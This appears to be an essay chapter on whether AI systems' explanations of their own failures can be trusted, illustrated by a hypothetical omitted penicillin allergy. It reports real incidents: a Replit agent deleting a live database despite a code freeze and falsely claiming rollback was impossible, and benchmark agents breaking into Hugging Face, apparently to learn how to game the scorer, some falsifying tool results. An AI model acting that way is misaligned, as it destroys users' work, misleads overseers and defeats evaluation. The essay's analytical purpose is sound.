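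Doi and colleagues checked whether the trained model had merely learned a fixed list of words. It had not, since it picked words such as "hate" and "not" for sentiment but "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics. However, most readers would pick the same words. The training may have taught the models to recognise revealing words in general, and the researchers did not test whether another model could have identified them equally well.

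### From planted hints to ordinary conversations

Most of this training used either causes that researchers had planted or simple texts in which a single word could matter. The researchers who traced one of Gemma 3's errors to the variable names "max" and "min" trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model on a broader set of examples, thousands of unexpected behaviours drawn mainly from real users' prompts.

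In one version, the models learned to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. This improved both models on every test, including planted hints, which were not in the training. In the other, they learned to write open-ended explanations of what had caused the behaviour. On planted hints, only the larger model improved noticeably, from 0.59 to 0.68. The explanations also helped weaker observers predict the effects of edits but made stronger observers less accurate. Predicting the effect of a suggested cause is evidently easier to teach than finding the cause.

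The same researchers found no privileged access. Llama 3.1 8B trained on Qwen's cases predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true in reverse. Both were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversations. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' results for hints from the same two models, and the researchers can't explain the difference. It may be partly because an exam answer is a single letter, which is easier for a model to simulate than a long response to a user.

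### Reports about omissions

None of these studies trained a model to report why it had left something out, or tested whether it could. A stated weight near zero is the closest thing to such a report, since a model that gives noise a weight of zero is reporting that it ignored noise. The models in the work on coupling also learned to recognise when removing a hint would make no difference. But a weight describes a preference that holds across many choices between products with the same five attributes, whereas whether a summary includes an allergy can also depend on the length limit and everything else in the record.

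Researchers could extend Plunkett and colleagues' design to cover this by training a model to write summaries according to hidden weights for allergies, blood results and other kinds of information, then varying the length limit. The summaries would omit some allergies because of their low weight and others for lack of room, and the researchers would know which reason applied to each omission.

Training like Cheah and colleagues' could even make explanations of omissions worse. Their reward penalises an explanation for mentioning anything that did not affect the model's answer. If the penicillin allergy had no effect on the summary, the reward would favour an explanation that doesn't mention it, even though the doctor is asking about the allergy.

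## What to do when a system is asked why it failed

Nobody has yet trained a model to explain its omissions reliably, but people already ask AI systems why they failed, and some act on the answers. The answers became public in two incidents from the summer of 2025, so outsiders could compare them with other evidence.

### A deleted database and a suspended account

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a "code freeze", meaning that the agent should change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and posted its answers on X.

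| What the agent wrote | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| It had run commands without permission | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data |
| It had violated explicit instructions | Lemkin reports eleven warnings in capital letters, but did not post his exact prompts |
| It had panicked when database queries came back empty | Nobody appears to have tested this |
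| It had destroyed months of work | Lemkin recovered the data, and the project seems to have been quite new |
| A rollback could not restore the database | The rollback worked |

The agent could probably read Lemkin's instructions and its own commands in the conversation, so it needed no special knowledge of itself to make the first two admissions. The claim about the rollback was the easiest to check and could have done the most further harm. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

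The claim about panic is harder to assess. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic later showed that steering a related model with a "desperate" vector can change its behaviour, so the agent's word "panicked" may mean something. But nobody measured the agent's activations, and it could have learned the phrase from people, who often say they panicked after making a terrible mistake.

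SaaStr also describes the agent as panicking, but says the biggest problem was that the development and live versions of the application shared one database. The shared database explains how the agent could delete live data, but not why it issued the command. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development and live databases, which protects the live data whether or not the agent panicked.

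A month later, X briefly suspended the account of xAI's chatbot Grok. Rizwan (2025) reported in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* that Grok first called a screenshot of the suspension fake. Grok then told users that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza. According to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), it also blamed technical bugs, X's rules on hateful conduct and wrong answers that users had reported. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* adds that Grok told a reporter that a July update had loosened its filters.

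The cause of the suspension is still unclear. RTHK reported that there was no official explanation, while Gizmodo wrote that X had vaguely cited "inappropriate posts". Musk called it "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason. He isn't a neutral source, but he was probably right about Grok. The platform made the decision, which left no trace in the model's activations. Grok could therefore only guess or repeat what it found elsewhere. The doctor's question about the allergy is more promising because the model wrote the summary.

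Grok's answers also suggest an easy check, asking the same question in several separate conversations. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is false, but answers that agree may still be wrong, because a model can produce the same plausible story every time.

In the same month, the journalist Benj Edwards used both incidents to argue against asking chatbots about their mistakes, in an Ars Technica article also carried by Wired. He argued that there is no continuing person behind a chatbot who remembers the failure and can explain it. A model also has little information about the other parts of a product, such as its moderation system. The wording of the question affects the answer too, because a worried user who asks whether everything is lost makes the model more likely to say yes.

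### Judging motives from what agents wrote at the time

Investigators of a more serious incident had a better source than answers given afterwards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's early account was that the agents did this to steal solutions to the benchmark.

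Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged instead that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had made it unavailable even to its own researchers. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning traces, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

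In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt reports that the most common reason agents gave in the traces for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. The agents wrote these reasons down while deciding what to do, much like people thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon considered people's think-aloud reports more reliable than reasons given afterwards.

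The agents' situation and actions offer some support. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so they would have had little interest in finding legitimate solutions. Activity against Hugging Face also fell sharply after the agents found nothing useful about the scorer. But many of the runs ended at about the same time, so the drop is weak evidence of what the agents wanted.

The traces also showed that the agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI used no such check, so someone who knew only the real scoring rules would have struggled to explain why the agents went to so much trouble.

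Wijk and colleagues are cautious about their conclusion, so they write that the attack "seemed" to have this motive. There was far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators noticed no lies, but could not rule them out. They are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

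Agents had falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents showed little inclination to falsify their reasoning, which is mildly reassuring because the reasoning is the part of the record that matters most for understanding motives.

Readers can check only a little of this, because OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning and could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

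Even an accurate trace may leave out part of the cause. One researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they took on each other's requests, but examining that was outside the agreed scope. An agent could follow such a habit without writing it down, just as models often follow a planted hint without mentioning it. One could test the stated motive in a closed simulation by telling some agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the final answer. If the stated motive is the real one, those agents should stop trying to find out how the scorer works.

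### Whether to disregard, weigh or use an explanation

People who would disregard self-explanations altogether can point to the Replit and Grok cases, and to Sarkar's argument that the explanation comes from outside the process it describes. One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* likewise compares questioning a chatbot about itself to starting "a creative writing exercise". The best argument for this policy is the practical one that a fluent explanation is easy for the system to produce but can persuade a user to stop looking for the real cause.

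Some self-explanations do carry information. They help observers predict a model's later answers, and Lindsey's experiments show that a model's account of an earlier response can depend partly on its earlier activations. Reading the agents' traces also corrected a mistaken account of their motives. Someone who ignores every explanation loses this information and some useful suggestions about what to test.

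The alternative is to treat an explanation as evidence, like the statement of a witness who may be wrong. How much it should change the doctor's mind depends on how often the model would give the same explanation if it were false:

odds after = odds before × P(explanation, if true) ÷ P(explanation, if false)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a focus on the present admission caused the omission. Suppose also that the model gives this explanation in 80% of the cases where it is true and 70% of those where it is false. Getting the explanation should then raise the doctor's estimate to only 53%, which is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7). If the model gave the explanation in just 10% of the cases where it was false, the estimate should rise to 89%.

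The problem with this position is that nobody has measured these rates for omissions. The explanation may be so generally plausible that the model would give it whatever the cause, in which case it should count for almost nothing. A statement deserves more weight if the model would be unlikely to make it without good reason. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which chatbots judged their own accuracy poorly, but it still advises users to take an admission of low confidence as a good sign that the answer cannot be trusted.

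The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) proposes also judging explanations by their *actionability*, meaning whether they help people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. On this view, an explanation is an argument for a person to examine. For instance, a model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who can check each argument against the patient without knowing how the model produced it. Researchers could measure the benefit directly by comparing the accuracy and speed of people's decisions with and without the explanations.

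This works well for arguments about the patient, but less well for an explanation of a failure. When the doctor asks why the allergy is missing, she wants to know what caused the omission, and examining the patient won't tell her. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they present actionability as a supplement to faithfulness. They also cite research in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Their paper contains no experiment of its own, so it remains to be shown that explanations designed this way would lead to better decisions.

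The most defensible approach to failures combines parts of all these positions. The doctor can use the model's explanation to decide what to test, while giving it little weight until she has run the test. The explanation is useful even if the model has no access to its own reasons, because a guess can still predict something she can check.

### Investigating the missing allergy

The doctor should correct the summary first, since she can do that without knowing the cause. She should also save the record, the request, the original summary and the model's explanation. Then she needs to check the text the model received. The hospital's software might have cut the record off after page three, or failed to read a scanned page. In that case the model never received the note about the allergy, and its claim to have concentrated on more relevant information would be false.

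If the allergy was there, the next step is to run the request again with changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model can give different answers to the same input, that removing a single comma can sometimes change the result, and that an unnatural edit can itself change how the model behaves. Each version therefore needs more than one run, and each edit needs a suitable comparison. In this example, a hospital analyst runs eight versions 20 times each. All the counts are invented.

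| Version | Summaries that mention the allergy, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original record and request | 4 |
| One page allowed instead of half a page | 6 |
| "Report everything clinically significant", still in half a page | 18 |
| Allergy moved from page four to page one | 5 |
| Allergy reworded as "ALLERGY: PENICILLIN (ANAPHYLAXIS)" | 6 |
| A harmless sentence moved from page four to page one | 4 |
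| Added sentence: the patient is due to receive penicillin this week | 16 |
| Added sentence: the ward has moved its penicillin to another cupboard | 7 |

In the first row, 16 of the 20 repeated summaries also leave out the allergy, so the omission was not a one-off. But with only 20 runs, the model's true rate of mentioning the allergy could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, which makes small differences between rows weak evidence of a real difference.

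The broad instruction is the check that Shin used, except that the length limit stays the same. The model now includes the allergy 18 times, so it can recognise the allergy as important in this record and fit it into half a page. Doubling the length raised the count only from 4 to 6, which could easily be chance. If the model had blamed the length limit, the doctor would have good reason to reject its explanation.

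Moving or rewording the allergy made no clear difference either. The counts of 5 and 6 make it unlikely that position or wording is the main cause, but they don't exclude a smaller effect, because 20 runs of each version would usually fail to detect a rise from 20% to 40%. If the allergy had appeared in 17 summaries after the move, its position would have been a likely cause, unless moving the harmless sentence had raised the count just as much. In that case, the analyst would have had to suspect the editing rather than the allergy's position.

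A second model can now compare the original summaries with the record. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that it should first list the important facts without seeing the summaries, then check the summaries for each fact separately. Suppose it finds that a typical summary contains 13 of 15 facts about the current infection but only 1 of 10 from earlier admissions, and the doctor confirms this by reading a few summaries herself. The missing allergy is then part of a pattern. This pattern fits the first model's explanation, but it also fits others, since the older facts might come later in the record or have less text about them.

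The last two rows test the model's explanation that it had concentrated on the present admission. A planned course of penicillin makes the allergy relevant to that admission. The sentence about the cupboard is a control, because it uses the word "penicillin" but doesn't make the allergy any more relevant.

The allergy appears in 16 summaries with the sentence about the planned treatment and in 7 with the sentence about the cupboard. If the two sentences had the same effect, a gap at least this large would occur only about once in a hundred such comparisons. The explanation passed a test it could have failed. If both counts had been 16, the word alone could have accounted for the rise. If both had stayed near 4, making the allergy relevant would have had no visible effect, and the doctor would have had little reason to believe the explanation.

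These results show how the model usually behaves with this record, but they can't prove what happened in the run that produced the original summary. They also don't show that the model had special access to the cause of its own output, since a different model given the record and the summary might have suggested the same cause.

Even when penicillin is planned, the invented model leaves out the allergy in 4 of 20 summaries. An explanation can therefore be broadly right about the cause of a failure while the system remains unsafe.

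### How much checking the stakes justify

If a system leaves an item out of the notes of a routine meeting, an investigation with 160 summaries would be far too much. The user can ask why the item is missing, change the request and read the new version. If the explanation was false, the user has to try once more. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise accept that people may leave the whole judgement to a model when little depends on it.

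What matters is the cost of acting on an explanation that turns out to be false. Checking is worthwhile when

P(explanation is false) × harm from acting on it > cost of checking

In Mayne and colleagues' prediction tests, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, and the rate could be higher for explanations of omissions. That may be tolerable for summaries of meetings, but not for summaries of patient records. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and the hospital acts on a false explanation, it could change the wrong thing, and the next summary could omit the allergy too.

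When the stakes are high, the repair also needs to be tested. Suppose the hospital adds "always list drug allergies" to the request, and the allergy appears in all 20 summaries. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. It would be safer for ordinary software to copy the allergy list from the record into every summary, without passing it through the model. Like Replit's separate databases, this protects against the failure whatever caused it. Someone still has to check that the list is complete, since an allergy that appears only in a doctor's notes would not be copied.

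Herrewijnen and colleagues think that when a system acts without a person watching, explanations can help developers and regulators examine its decisions afterwards, but that when the stakes are high, explanations must come with monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

In an emergency, there may be no time to investigate causes. The user should then check whichever claim the next decision depends on. Lemkin needed to know whether he could restore the database, and he found out by trying the rollback. He could consider later whether the agent had panicked.
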